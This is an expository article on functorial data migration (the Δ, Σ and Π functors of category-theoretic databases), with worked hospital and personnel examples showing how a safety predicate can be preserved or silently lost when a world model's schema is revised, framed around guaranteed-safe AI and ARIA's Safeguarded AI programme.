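# Functorial data migration as a way to carry safety predicates between database schemas and world models

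## Schemas as categories, and the problem of a changed model

Functorial data migration is a mathematical method for moving data between databases with different designs. A database's design, called its schema, consists of tables, columns that link them, and rules the data must obey. The method treats a schema as a category (roughly, a collection of objects joined by arrows that can be chained together) and the data as a functor, a structure-preserving map that turns each table into a set of rows and each column into a function. A mapping from one schema to another is also a functor, and each such mapping gives three standard ways of moving data, written Δ, Σ and Π.

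The method developed around data integration, where two organisations hold related records in different forms. A similar problem arises when someone revises a model that a safety argument depends on. A safety predicate is a condition that separates a system's permitted states from its forbidden ones, and engineers have to write it in the variables of some model. If a revision splits a variable, merges two, or keeps a name but changes its definition, the old predicate refers to things the new model doesn't contain, and someone must restate it. A mistake in the restatement is hard to spot because the result is still a well-formed condition.

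### A hospital with one supply, then two

An invented example shows the difficulty. A model of a hospital's electricity has a table of wards and a table of supplies. Each ward's fedBy column points to a supply, and each supply has a rating in whole kilowatts. The safety predicate is "every ward's supply is rated at least 5".

Later the engineers replace the Supply table with two tables, Mains and Backup. Each ward now has two columns, mainFeed and backupFeed.

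| Model | Table | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Ward | fedBy (points to Supply) |
| Old | Supply | rating (whole number, kW) |
| New | Ward | mainFeed (points to Mains), backupFeed (points to Backup) |
| New | Mains | rating (whole number, kW) |
| New | Backup | rating (whole number, kW) |

The hospital has two wards, w1 and w2. They share one mains unit, and each has its own backup.

| Ward | mainFeed | Mains rating | backupFeed | Backup rating |
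|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | m1 | 50 | b1 | 10 |
| w2 | m1 | 50 | b2 | 3 |

This hospital counts as safe if the new predicate requires a mains rating of at least 5, or a rating of at least 5 on at least one feed. If the predicate requires a backup rating of at least 5, or at least 5 on both feeds, then w2 fails. The old sentence doesn't determine which of these predicates to use, because the old model had a single word, "supply", for what are now two things. Whoever wrote the sentence may have been thinking of normal running or of a power cut.

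### Where the problem arises in guaranteed-safe AI

Restatements of this kind matter to the family of AI safety methods that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. These methods have three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model, or at least a bound on the probability of failure. The specification uses the model's own terms, so the model has to describe the world finely enough to express it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a more abstract model may make a specification easier to write and verify but predict less accurately, which gives engineers a reason to move between coarser and finer versions. Writing from a safety engineering perspective,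 Zou (2026) observed in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that safety constraints often stay outside today's learned world models. Perception models, simulators, runtime monitors and safety cases may each encode a different reading of the operating limits, and she expects it to get harder to keep them consistent as systems become more adaptive.

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), works along these lines. In its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024), ARIA asked researchers for formal languages for world models and specifications, and for "version control" of both, meaning incremental updates or patches. In a mailing-list post the next month, *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, Dougherty (2024) asked why standard software tools such as git and lockfiles wouldn't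 do. One answer is that git would record the deletion of Supply without working out what should happen to the predicate. An interview that ARIA (2025) published in November of that year covers the decision to abandon the programme's machine-learning strand and widen the tooling strand to mathematical assurance more generally. Versioning remains a goal. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, wants a store in which merges operate on structured objects instead of text, and in which a merge conflict identifies the constraint that broke. She also expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as machines take over proof search. The thesis presents these as goals and doesn't specify a method.

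### Categories and schemas

A category consists of objects and arrows. Each arrow runs from one object to another, or back to the same one. Two arrows that meet head to tail compose into a single arrow, and a chain of three gives the same result whichever pair is composed first. Every object also has an identity arrow, and composing it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged. The old hospital model fits this definition as follows, with Int standing for the whole numbers.

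| Part of a category | In the old hospital model |
|---|---|
| Objects | Ward, Supply, Int |
| Arrows that the designer draws | fedBy: Ward → Supply; rating: Supply → Int |
| Composite arrow | fedBy then rating: Ward → Int ("the rating of this ward's supply") |
| Identity arrows | one each on Ward, Supply and Int |

So this category has six arrows, though the designer drew only two. The composite is the one that matters for safety, because "at least 5" is a condition on its values.

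This section treats schemas as categories, following *Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak, 2010), which gave the method its present form. A schema is a graph, with tables as points and columns as arrows, together with a list of equations between paths. An equation declares that two paths through the tables always lead to the same row. If two paths are equal, they stay equal when the same arrow is added to the start or end of both. In Spivak's example, a working landline is always in the region of its area code, so the two paths from phone to region are equal. A mobile phone may be in a different region, so the designer leaves the equation out. The two schemas have the same graph and differ only in that equation.

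Another of his examples is a company in which every employee has a manager and a department, and every department has a secretary. The schema has two equations: a manager works in the same department as the employees she manages, and a department's secretary works in that department.

| Employee | Manager | Department |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 103 | q10 |
| 102 | 102 | x02 |
| 103 | 103 | q10 |

Employee 101's manager is 103, whose department is q10. Employee 101's own department is also q10, so the first equation holds for this row. The data are valid only if it holds for every row. The hospital schemas have no such equations, which keeps the arithmetic short but means they constrain the data less than most real schemas do.

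### Functors and instances

A functor maps one category to another, sending objects to objects and arrows to arrows while preserving sources, targets, identities and composition. A functor between schemas is called a schema mapping. It sends each table to a table and each column to a path of zero or more columns. The path must start at the image of the column's source table and end at the image of its target table. Any equation in the first schema must still hold in the second after translation. Here is a schema mapping from the old hospital schema to the new one.

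| Old schema | New schema |
|---|---|
| Ward | Ward |
| Supply | Mains |
| Int | Int |
| fedBy | mainFeed |
| rating of a Supply | rating of a Mains |

The mapping satisfies every condition in the definition, and so does the one that sends Supply to Backup and fedBy to backupFeed. Category theory rules out inconsistent mappings, such as one that sends Supply to Backup and fedBy to mainFeed, but it offers no way to choose between the two valid ones.

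An instance is the data on a schema at one moment, and it is again a functor, this time from the schema to the category of sets, whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions. For a model of a physical system, an instance is a state. One state of the old hospital model looks like this:

| Part of the old schema | What the instance assigns to it |
|---|---|
| Ward | the set {w1, w2} |
| Supply | the set {s1} |
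| Int | the set of whole numbers |
| fedBy | the function that sends w1 to s1 and w2 to s1 |
| rating | the function that sends s1 to 50 |

Because columns are functions, no cell can be empty. The old model therefore cannot represent a ward without a supply, and the new one cannot represent a ward without a backup. These restrictions are substantive claims about the hospital, and describing a ward that has lost its backup requires another schema.

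### Homomorphisms

A homomorphism is a way to compare two states of one model. It sends each row of the first state to a row of the same table in the second, such that following a column and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then following the column. In the table below, the first state has two supplies and the second has one.

| Row in the first state | Its columns | Goes to | Its columns in the second state |
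|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | fedBy s1 | w1 | fedBy s |
| w2 | fedBy s2 | w2 | fedBy s |
| s1 | rating 50 | s | rating 50 |
| s2 | rating 50 | s | rating 50 |

This homomorphism merges two rows, while others embed a state in a larger one. Spivak sorts database changes by the direction of the map. Insertions and merges give a homomorphism from the old data to the new, while deletions and splits give one from the new data to the old. He proves that any sequence of changes is equivalent to a single step of deletions and splits followed by a single step of insertions and merges.

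### The typeside

The bare functorial model does not distinguish the number 50 from the row name s1. Both are elements of sets, and a homomorphism may rename either. Schultz and Wisnesky (2015) call this the attribute problem in *Algebraic Data Integration*. In their example, the bare model treats a table of three people named Alice, Bob and Sue as equivalent (isomorphic) to a table with the same ages and salaries but the names Amy, Bill and Susan. The problem is more serious for a safety predicate, because a state in which b2 has a rating of 3 becomes equivalent to one in which b2 has a rating of 30. The condition "at least 5" then has no stable meaning.

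The remedy is a typeside, a fixed collection of data types and operations defined alongside the tables and shared by every instance. Homomorphisms may rename rows but must not change the values.

| Part of a typeside | Examples |
|---|---|
| Types | Int, String, Bool (true or false) |
| Constants | 5, 50, true |
| Operations | min and plus, which take two numbers to a number; atLeast, which takes two numbers to true or false |
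| Equations | min(10, 3) = 3; atLeast(3, 5) = false |

With a typeside, repairing the hospital looks different. Suppose the engineers replace w2's backup, b2, with one rated 6. There is no homomorphism from the old state to the new one, because b2 would have to map to a backup rated 3, and the new state has none. There is none in the other direction either. In Spivak's terms, the repair takes both steps, first removing w2 and b2 (w2 must be removed too because its backupFeed cell can't be empty), then inserting them again with the new rating.

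### Predicates

A predicate on a schema is a condition that each instance either meets or fails. The old hospital predicate requires atLeast(w.fedBy.rating, 5) to be true for every row w of Ward.

| State of the old model | Does the predicate hold? |
|---|---|
| w1 and w2 both fed by s1, rated 50 | Yes |
| w1 fed by s1, rated 50; w2 fed by s2, rated 3 | No, because of w2 |
| No wards; one supply rated 3 | Yes, because there is no ward to break it |

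The last row matters because a migration that loses wards can turn an unsafe state into one that passes the safety predicate.

It is better to keep the schema broad enough to hold unsafe states and to state the predicate separately than to write the predicate into the schema as an equation. An equation is often the right choice for an ordinary database, since it keeps bad data out. In a safety model, however, it would make every state satisfy the predicate by definition, so the model could no longer describe the accidents it is meant to prevent. In Schultz and Wisnesky's version of the theory, entering a ward fed by a supply rated 3 under such an equation would produce an inconsistent instance, from which one could derive that false equals true.

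### Adjunctions

Given a schema mapping from an old schema to a new one, Δ converts new data to the old schema. Σ and Π convert old data to the new schema. Each is defined as an adjoint of Δ, which informally means the best approximation to an inverse of Δ from one side.

Rounding is a familiar example. No whole number equals 3.4, but 4 is the smallest whole number above it and 3 is the largest below it. Which one is the best answer depends on whether we are rounding up or down.

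For data, homomorphisms take the place of "less than or equal to". Given a state of the old model, there may be no new state that Δ reads back as exactly that state. Σ gives the best approximation from one side. The old state maps into the reading of Σ's result, and any map from the old state into the reading of another new state factors through Σ's result in exactly one way. Π gives the best approximation from the other side, where the reading maps into the old state. Spivak shows from standard theorems of category theory that Σ and Π exist for every schema mapping when rows form ordinary sets. He also notes that the round trips lose nothing only when the mapping is an equivalence, which means, roughly, that the two schemas can hold the same information.

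"Best" here refers only to a ranking of states by the homomorphisms between them, which don't measure danger. The theorem that Σ produces the best approximation of a safe state therefore doesn't guarantee that the approximation is safe.

### From sketches to CQL

The idea of treating a schema as a category and data as a functor into sets goes back to Robert Rosebrugh and others in the late 1990s. Several groups built related models in the following years. According to Spivak, most of them used sketches, which are richer than categories and can express more kinds of rule. Spivak used categories instead because the earlier models were complicated, which may have put people off, and because maps between sketches do not in general induce migration functors as maps between categories do. His category of schemas is equivalent to the category of small categories, so that, in his words, "every theorem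 about small categories becomes a theorem about databases". But his schemas can only state rules as equations between paths, and many safety conditions that an engineer might want to impose do not have that form.

Wisnesky's *Functorial Data Migration* (2015), a separate paper from Spivak's of the same main title, presented software called FQL, the Functorial Query Language, through a supply-chain example developed with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Wisnesky, Rosebrugh's model could store only meaningless identifiers, not strings or integers, and could not work with SQL, the standard database language, so FQL used an extended model. Its successor AQL, the Algebraic Query Language, described by Schultz and Wisnesky, recast schemas and instances as systems of equations over a typeside. The tool is now called CQL, the Categorical Query Language, and is open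 source.

### The nearest existing uses

Nobody seems to have published a case in which Δ, Σ and Π carry a safety predicate from one world model to another. The closest use is probably at Conexus AI, the company that Wisnesky leads. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025), a mathematician's survey of his colleagues' work, mentions that the company applies functorial data migration and related methods to checking the outputs of large language models. This checks data against a schema that does not change.

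ARIA's programme is also related, since many of its 22 listed theory projects are categorical, though none has data migration in its title. The project descriptions that Baez reproduces include a foundation for "semantic version control" at Oxford and a programming language at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification meant to handle Kan extensions, the general construction behind Σ and Π. The textbook *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) covers data migration in its third chapter and safety proofs in its seventh, but the safety proofs use temporal logic and a different part of category theory. So the theory for moving the hospital's data is well developed, but there is no worked precedent for moving its safety predicate.

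## What the three migration functors do to data

The functors Δ, Σ and Π have exact formulas, and their results on small tables can be computed by hand. Let F be a schema mapping from an old schema S to a new schema T. Let I be an instance on S and J an instance on T, and let s be a table of S and t a table of T.

### The formulas

Δ reads new data in the old form by composition with F:

Δ(J)(s) = J(F(s))

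Δ fills each old table s with the rows of the new table F(s), and fills each old column by following the path in T that F assigns to it. When F sends two old tables to the same new table, Δ copies that table's rows into both. When F sends no old table to a new table, Δ drops that new table.

Going forward is harder, because F may send several old tables to t, or none. The formulas for Σ and Π, which Spivak (2013) sets out in *Category Theory for Scientists (Old Version)*, use the paths in T that connect t with the images of old tables:

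Σ(I)(t) = the colimit of I(s) over all pairs (s, p), where p is a path from F(s) to t

Π(I)(t) = the limit of I(s) over all pairs (s, p), where p is a path from t to F(s)

A colimit of sets is a union that keeps the sets separate, with certain elements then merged. A limit of sets is a product, meaning all the ways to choose one element from each set, with the choices that disagree removed. The old columns determine which elements merge and which choices disagree. In the table below, x.c is the row that column c gives for row x, and F(c);p is the path F(c) followed by the path p.

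| Functor | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Copy the rows of F(s) into each old table s | Drop the new tables and columns that F doesn't reach |
| Σ | Unite: list every pair (x, p) of an old row x and a path p from the image of its table to t | Merge: for each old column c, treat (x, F(c);p) and (x.c, p) as one row |
| Π | Multiply: for each path p from t to the image of an old table, choose a row of that old table, in every possible way | Filter: keep a choice only if the row chosen for p;F(c) is x.c, where x is the row chosen for p |

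A join, the standard database operation that matches rows of two tables, is a product followed by a filter. Its dual is a union followed by a merge. Schultz and Wisnesky write that they had not seen anyone describe that operation as the dual of a join in the relational database literature.

Σ also has a definition by substitution, which is easier to picture. It treats the old data as a list of facts, such as w1.fedBy = s1 and s1.rating = 50, then replaces each old name with its image under F and derives whatever follows in T. If F sends Supply to Mains, the first fact becomes w1.mainFeed = s1. The new schema also requires w1.backupFeed to be a row, so Σ adds one, but the old facts don't determine its rating.

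### Three people in two tables

Schultz and Wisnesky illustrate all three functors with one example. The old schema has a table N1 with columns for name and salary, and a table N2 with a column for age. The new schema has a single table N with all three columns. F sends N1 and N2 to N, and each column to the column of the same name. Here is an instance on the new schema:

| Row of N | Name | Salary | Age |
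|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | $100 | 20 |
| 2 | Bob | $250 | 20 |
| 3 | Sue | $300 | 30 |

Δ copies the three rows into both old tables and drops the columns that each lacks.

| Row of N1 | Name | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | $100 |
| 2 | Bob | $250 |
| 3 | Sue | $300 |

| Row of N2 | Age |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 |

N2 keeps two rows with age 20 because a row's identity is separate from its values. But nothing in the old schema links N2's rows to N1's, so the information about who is 30 is lost.

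Σ takes the two old tables, N1 and N2, and combines their rows in N. The old schema has no column linking N1 and N2, so no rows merge, and N gets six rows.

| Row of N | Name | Salary | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Alice | $100 | a.age |
| b | Bob | $250 | b.age |
| c | Sue | $300 | c.age |
| d | d.name | d.salary | 20 |
| e | e.name | e.salary | 20 |
| f | f.name | f.salary | 30 |

Entries such as a.age are labelled nulls, which the formula produces without any special rule. No old column gives a known value for the pair of row a and the path "age", so the pair becomes a new element among the numbers. Someone who later learns the value can equate a.age with it. Until then, a comparison such as atLeast(a.age, 18) is itself a null of type Bool, so a predicate on the migrated data may be neither true nor false.

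Π combines the tables instead. Each cell below is one row of the new table N, and there are nine.

| | N2 row 1 (age 20) | N2 row 2 (age 20) | N2 row 3 (age 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 row 1 | Alice, $100, 20 | Alice, $100, 20 | Alice, $100, 30 |
| N1 row 2 | Bob, $250, 20 | Bob, $250, 20 | Bob, $250, 30 |
| N1 row 3 | Sue, $300, 20 | Sue, $300, 20 | Sue, $300, 30 |

All the values in this table are known, but most of the rows don't describe a real person. The three true rows are on the diagonal, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the others.

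Σ and Π fill gaps differently. Suppose N also had a column for height in whole centimetres, which neither old table supplies. Σ would put a null in that column in each of its six rows, while Π would make a copy of each of its nine rows for every whole number, because any height is consistent with the old data.

### When the old tables overlap

In that example the filter in Π removed nothing, because the old tables had no column in common. Spivak's textbook gives an example where both old tables have columns for first and last names. One also has social security numbers and covers three people, and the other also has salaries and covers four. F sends both to a single table with all four columns.

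Π pairs each social security record with each salary record, which gives twelve pairs, and keeps the two that agree on both names, Sue Smith and Alice Jones. It drops Bob Smith, who has no salary record, and Sam Miller and Carl Pratt, who have no social security record. Σ keeps all seven rows. Alice Jones appears twice, once with a null salary and once with a null social security number, because the new schema has no rule that two people with the same name are the same person. If the rows were wards, Π could remove the ward that makes a state unsafe, and Σ could list one ward as two.

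### A column from N1 to N2

A second figure in Schultz and Wisnesky's paper adds a column to the old schema, here called ageRow, that runs from N1 to N2. F sends ageRow to the path of length zero on N, so a person and the row with that person's age are the same row of the new table.

Δ now fills ageRow, so each row of N1 points to the matching row of N2, and joining the two tables recovers N. For Σ and Π, suppose that ageRow sends rows 1, 2 and 3 of N1 to rows 1, 2 and 3 of N2, respectively. Σ unites the six rows as before, then merges each N1 row with the N2 row it points to, which leaves three complete rows. Π forms the nine pairs and keeps the three in which the N1 row points to the N2 row, which are the diagonal cells of the grid. In this case, both functors return the original table N.

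Σ and Π agree here because ageRow matches the rows one to one. Schultz and Wisnesky claim only that Σ gives a join for the instance in their figure. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob, who are both 20, both point to row 1 of N2, and nobody points to row 2. Π still gives one row for each of the three people. Σ merges Alice and Bob into one row, because it equates both with row 1, and turns row 2 into a person with unknown name and salary.

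The merged row's name must equal both "Alice" and "Bob", and its salary must equal both 100 and 250. Since atLeast(100, 200) is false and atLeast(250, 200) is true, false = true is now provable in the instance. The old data were consistent and the mapping was valid, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. Schultz and Wisnesky advise care with Σ because it can add equations between data values, which Δ and Π never do.

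### Two correspondences between homomorphisms

That Σ is the left adjoint of Δ and Π the right adjoint amounts to two one-to-one correspondences:

- homomorphisms from Σ(I) to J correspond to homomorphisms from I to Δ(J);
- homomorphisms from Δ(J) to I correspond to homomorphisms from J to Π(I).

We can check both by counting, using the earlier schema without ageRow. Let J be the three-row table N and let I be the pair of tables N1 and N2, which is also Δ(J).

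A homomorphism from Σ(I) to J must preserve known values but may send a null to any value. Row a must go to Alice, row b to Bob, and rows c and f to Sue. Rows d and e have only an age, 20, so each can go to Alice or Bob, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 homomorphisms. A homomorphism from I to Δ(J) is fixed on N1. In N2, each of the two rows of I with age 20 can go to either row of Δ(J) with age 20, which again gives 4.

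For Π, there are 4 homomorphisms from Δ(J) to I by the same reasoning. A homomorphism from J to Π(I) can send Alice's row to either of the two grid cells that read "Alice, $100, 20". Bob's row also has two options and Sue's has one, so there are 4 homomorphisms from J to Π(I) as well.

The first correspondence makes Σ the natural choice for assuming as little as possible, since Σ(I) contains only the old data and the consequences of the rules in T. Spivak suggests using it for a field of science whose schema changes over the years, by pushing each period's data forward along a chain of mappings and then taking the union. He adds that the union will have many nulls, which someone has to handle coherently. Schultz and Wisnesky confirm that migrating along two mappings in turn gives the same result as migrating along their composite, apart from the names of rows.

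*Directed Homotopy, Sectional Invariants, and Functorial Databases* (Carcacía-Campos, 2026) uses the second correspondence to prove that I and Π(I) have the same number of ways to pick one row from every table so that all the columns agree. Such a pick is a homomorphism from the instance that has a single row in each table. Δ turns the single-row instance on T into the single-row instance on S, so the correspondence matches picks from I with picks from Π(I). In the example, leaving out the data columns, we can pick any row of N1 together with any row of N2, which makes nine picks, and Π(I) has nine rows to pick from. With ageRow in the schema, both numbers fall to three.

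### Unit and counit

Data that go through one functor and back through its adjoint make a round trip, and there is always a standard homomorphism that compares the data with the result. To find it, apply the correspondences to an identity homomorphism. The identity on Σ(I) corresponds to a homomorphism from I to Δ(Σ(I)), which mathematicians call the unit. The identity on Δ(J) corresponds to a homomorphism from Σ(Δ(J)) to J, called the counit. Δ and Π have a unit and a counit as well. For the tables without ageRow, the four round trips look like this:

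| Start | Round trip | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 and N2, 3 rows each | Σ, then Δ | 6 rows each | Unit: from the start into the result |
| N, 3 rows | Δ, then Σ | 6 rows | Counit: from the result to the start |
| N, 3 rows | Δ, then Π | 9 rows | Unit: from the start into the result |
| N1 and N2, 3 rows each | Π, then Δ | 9 rows each | Counit: from the result to the start |

In the second line, the counit sends both rows a and d to Alice, because d came from the copy of Alice's row that Δ put in N2. In the third line, the unit sends each person to a cell on the diagonal. The direction of the comparison shows what kind of error to look for. After Σ and then Δ, each original row has an image in the result, but the result may contain extra rows or merge some of the originals. After Π and then Δ, each row of the result comes from an original row, but some originals may be missing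 and others may appear many times.

The definition of an adjunction also requires that applying Σ to the unit and then applying the counit return every row of Σ(I) to itself. In this example, Σ applied to the unit maps the six rows of Σ(I) into the twelve rows of Σ(Δ(Σ(I))), and the counit maps those twelve back to the six, returning each original row to itself.

### When a round trip returns the original data

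Old data return intact from a round trip through T if the mapping from S to T is fully faithful, which is a weaker condition than equivalence. A mapping is fully faithful if, for any two old tables, the paths between them in S match the paths between their images in T one to one, counting paths that the schema's equations make equal as one. T may add new tables, but it must not add new paths between old tables or equations that make different old paths equal.

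The proof is short. Schultz, Spivak and colleagues (2016), in *Algebraic Databases*, write the operation "unite and merge" with an integral sign, known as a coend. Let S(r, s) stand for the set of paths from table r to table s in S, and similarly for T. Then for an old table s:

Δ(Σ(I))(s) = Σ(I)(F(s)) ≅ ∫ʳ I(r) × T(F(r), F(s)) ≅ ∫ʳ I(r) × S(r, s) ≅ I(s)

The first step uses the definition of Δ, and the second uses the formula for Σ. The third replaces new paths with old ones, which requires F to be fully faithful. The last is the co-Yoneda lemma, a standard result that Schultz and colleagues compare to multiplying a vector by the identity matrix.

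A row of the round trip is a pair (x, q), where x is an old row and q is a path in T between the images of old tables. If F is fully faithful, q is the image of exactly one old path, and following that path from x gives an old row y. The merging step then identifies (x, q) with y, so the round trip contains exactly the old rows. For Π, a row of the round trip chooses one old row for each path out of s. These are old paths, so the row chosen for the path of length zero determines all the others.

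The converse holds too. One row of s generates an instance with one row for each path out of s. Σ turns it into the instance that one row of F(s) generates, which has one row for each path out of F(s). If Δ then gives back the original instance, the two sets of paths must match.

Suppose the hospital's engineers leave the old tables alone and add a table Ambulance, with a column basedAt that points to Ward. No new path runs between old tables, so the mapping is fully faithful, and both round trips return the old data exactly. Σ leaves Ambulance empty because no path leads to it from an old table, while Π creates exactly one ambulance for each ward.

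Splitting Supply into Mains and Backup fails the test, but only slightly. When Supply is sent to Mains, the old schema has one path from Ward to Int and the new one has two, because each ward now has a backup rating as well as a mains rating. Applying Σ and then Δ returns every ward and supply with the same cells as before, but adds two nulls to the whole numbers, one for each ward's unknown backup rating.

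Σ does more damage when the new schema adds equations. Suppose the old Supply table has an upstream column that points each supply to the one feeding it, with s1 fed by s2, s2 by s3, and s3 by itself. The new schema keeps the column but adds the equation "upstream followed by upstream equals upstream", so that no chain has more than one link. Σ then has to merge s2 with s3, because s1.upstream is s2 and s1.upstream.upstream is s3. If s2 has a rating of 10 and s3 a rating of 50, the merge also equates 10 with 50.

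Merging rows in a new table doesn't affect the old tables. Schultz and Wisnesky give an example in which data about amphibians move to a schema about animals, with a rule that each amphibian counts as a single animal. Suppose the old schema has tables for land animals, water animals and amphibians. The land table contains a cow and a frog, and the water table contains a fish and the same frog. Σ creates an Animal table with three rows, because the rule merges the frog's two entries. Migrating the data back still returns the old tables intact.

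With the column ageRow, whether a round trip preserves the data depends on which schema they start in. F is not fully faithful, because the old schema has no path from N2 back to N1 to match the zero-length path from N to itself. Data that start in N1 and N2 can therefore come back merged, as when Alice and Bob shared an age row. Data that start in N always return exactly, whether they go back through Σ or through Π.

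### One row can become infinitely many

In this example, the old schema has one table, Supply. The new schema adds a column to Supply, upstream, that points back to Supply. The new schema has no equations, and the old data are a single row, s1.

Every cell in the new schema needs a value, so s1 needs an upstream supply. Nothing requires that supply to be s1 itself, so Σ creates a new row, s1.upstream. That row also needs an upstream supply, and the process never ends, so a valid mapping turns one row of data into an infinite table. The formula gives the same result, because the rows of Σ(I) are the pairs of s1 with a path from Supply to Supply, and a path can go round the loop any number of times.

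Π gives a single row here, a supply that feeds itself. With two old rows, s1 and s2, it gives one row for every infinite sequence of s1s and s2s. There are uncountably many such sequences, whereas Σ produces at most countably many rows from finite data on a finite schema.

An equation can stop the growth. If upstream followed by upstream equals upstream, Σ turns the single row s1 into two rows, s1 and s1.upstream. Schultz and Wisnesky put a similar equation on the manager column of their company schema to keep the example finite. Three given employees become six rows, the three employees and a manager for each.

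### What each functor needs

So far the rows of a table have formed a set, but they can also form other structures. Spivak's 2010 paper mentions finite sets and topological spaces. If the rows form a topological space, every column has to be a continuous map. The conditions for all three functors to exist for every mapping are as follows.

| Functor | What the category of values must have |
|---|---|
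| Δ | Nothing in particular, since functors always compose |
| Σ | Colimits |
| Π | Limits |

The category of sets has all limits and colimits, but the category of finite sets has only some of them. As a result, Σ doesn't exist for the mapping in the upstream example if all data must be finite. Suppose Σ had a finite answer with k rows. By the first correspondence, that answer would have a homomorphism to a ring of k + 1 supplies, each feeding the next, with s1 sent to one of them. A homomorphism respects the upstream column, so its image would have to include the whole ring, but k rows can't cover k + 1. When S and T have only finitely many paths, the formulas need only finite limits and colimits, so finite data stay finite under all three functors, provided that Π doesn't have to fill a column from an infinite data type. A similar problem arises for models in which a column gives a probability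 distribution over rows, because the category of finite sets and such random columns lacks products, which Π needs.

To guarantee that Π exists, Schultz and Wisnesky rule out schema columns that start from a pair of rows, such as the common boss of two employees, or from a data type, such as the employee with a given number. They add that rules other than equations can also leave a mapping without a Π, such as the rule that two rows with the same value in some column must be the same row. A hospital would need a rule of that form to say that no two wards share a backup.

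## Writing down the mapping between the old and the new model

Δ, Σ and Π all start from a schema mapping, which someone has to write by hand. To carry a safety predicate, that person must decide the mapping's direction and whether to put the predicate inside the schema or next to it.

### Which way the mapping runs

"Every ward's supply is rated at least 5" is a condition on old states. To evaluate it on a new state, we must first convert that state into a table of wards and a table of supplies. So data must move from the new schema to the old one, whatever the direction of the mapping.

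If the mapping runs from the old model to the new one, Δ carries data from the new model to the old one, because Δ moves data against the direction of the mapping. If the mapping runs from new to old, either Σ or Π can carry the data, and they may give different results.

Δ is usually the better choice, since it only copies and drops rows. Σ and Π can go wrong even when the mapping obeys all the rules. In the hospital example, suppose we map the new schema back to the old one by sending Mains and Backup to Supply, and mainFeed and backupFeed to fedBy, which looks like the obvious way to undo the split. An old ward has only one supply, so Σ has to merge each ward's mains unit with its backup. Both wards share m1, so all three units become one row, and the instance is inconsistent because that row's rating must equal 50, 10 and 3 at once. Π keeps only the wards whose two units have the same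 rating. Neither ward qualifies, so the result is a hospital with no wards, which passes the old predicate.

Σ works well when no other table points to both parts. If the old model had only the Supply table, with the predicate "every supply is rated at least 5", Σ would list three supplies, rated 50, 10 and 3. The predicate would then correctly fail, because b2 is rated 3.

| Change | Example | Mapping | Functor that puts a new state in old terms | What to check |
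|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Supply becomes Source | Either direction, since each undoes the other | Any of the three, with the same result | That only the name changed |
| Splitting a table | Supply becomes Mains and Backup | Old to new, with Supply sent to one part | Δ | Whether the predicate was about that part |
| | | New to old, with both parts sent to Supply | Σ | Whether Σ merges rows |
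| Splitting a column | rating becomes base and reserve | Old to new, with rating sent to plus(base, reserve) | Δ | Whether the sum is the right combination |
| Merging tables | Mains and Backup become Supply | Old to new, with both sent to Supply | Δ | Every unit now appears in both old tables |
| Redefining a variable | rating changes from kilowatts to watts | Old to new, with rating sent to a conversion | Δ | That nobody mapped it by name |

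The rows on split columns and redefined variables depend on Schultz and Wisnesky's definition. It lets the mapping send a data column to any expression that the typeside operations can form from the new columns, not only to a path.

Redefinition is the most dangerous change in the table if the mapping leaves out the conversion. If someone maps rating to rating because the names match, w2's backup, which now has 3,000 in its rating cell, is read as 3,000 kilowatts and passes. The mapping is still valid because both columns hold whole numbers. Even with a conversion, the rounding matters. A 4,500-watt unit should fail a test for 5 kilowatts, and it does if the operation rounds down, but it passes if the operation rounds up.

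### When no single mapping will do

Most revisions add some things and remove others. Suppose the old Ward table also had a column for the floor number that has no counterpart in the new schema, and the new table has a column for the number of beds that has no counterpart in the old one. A valid mapping still exists in either direction, because floor could map to the mains rating (both are whole numbers), but such a mapping would be meaningless.

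*Database Queries and Constraints via Lifting Problems* (Spivak, 2012) models this kind of change as a zigzag, a chain of mappings that may point in alternating directions. For the hospital, one intermediate schema is enough, containing what the two models share: Ward, Supply, fedBy and rating.

| Step | Mapping | Functor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intermediate to new, with Supply sent to Backup | Δ | Wards and their backups, without floors |
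| 2 | Intermediate to old, with each name sent to itself | Σ | The same rows, with a labelled null for each floor |

The predicate on ratings can now be tested, and the nulls don't affect it. A predicate about wards on the ground floor would be neither true nor false. Using Π in step 2 would be worse because it would copy each ward once for every whole number.

Spivak proves that running an old query on data translated by a Δ step gives the same results as running the translated query on the new data. For a Σ step, he shows only that each result before the step yields one after it. A merge can also create new matches, so the Σ steps in a chain are the ones to inspect. He also suggests giving users access to a collection of queries instead of the whole database, which makes the effects of a revision easier to manage. A safety monitor that uses only the query "each ward with the rating of its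 supply" would need repair only when that query changes.

The other option is a query that computes the old tables from the new ones. For each old table, a CQL query specifies which new rows to combine, a condition they must meet, and a source for each column. The condition lets the query filter rows, which Δ can't do.

Suppose instead that the revision merged the old tables Mains and Backup into a single Supply table with a text column called kind. Δ would copy every unit into both old tables, but a query can fill Mains with only the units whose kind is "mains". The old mainFeed column has to point to a row of Mains, so the query is well-formed only if the new schema's equations imply that every ward's main feed has kind "mains". Schultz and Wisnesky give the conditions for this proof, which is done before any data is moved.

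If the new schema has no such equation, the check fails, as it should, because the new model allows a ward's main feed to be a backup unit, which could not be represented in the old model. A designer could get past the check by restricting the old Ward table to wards with correctly wired feeds. The query would then be well-formed, but a miswired ward would be missing from the old tables, so the predicate would never be tested on it.

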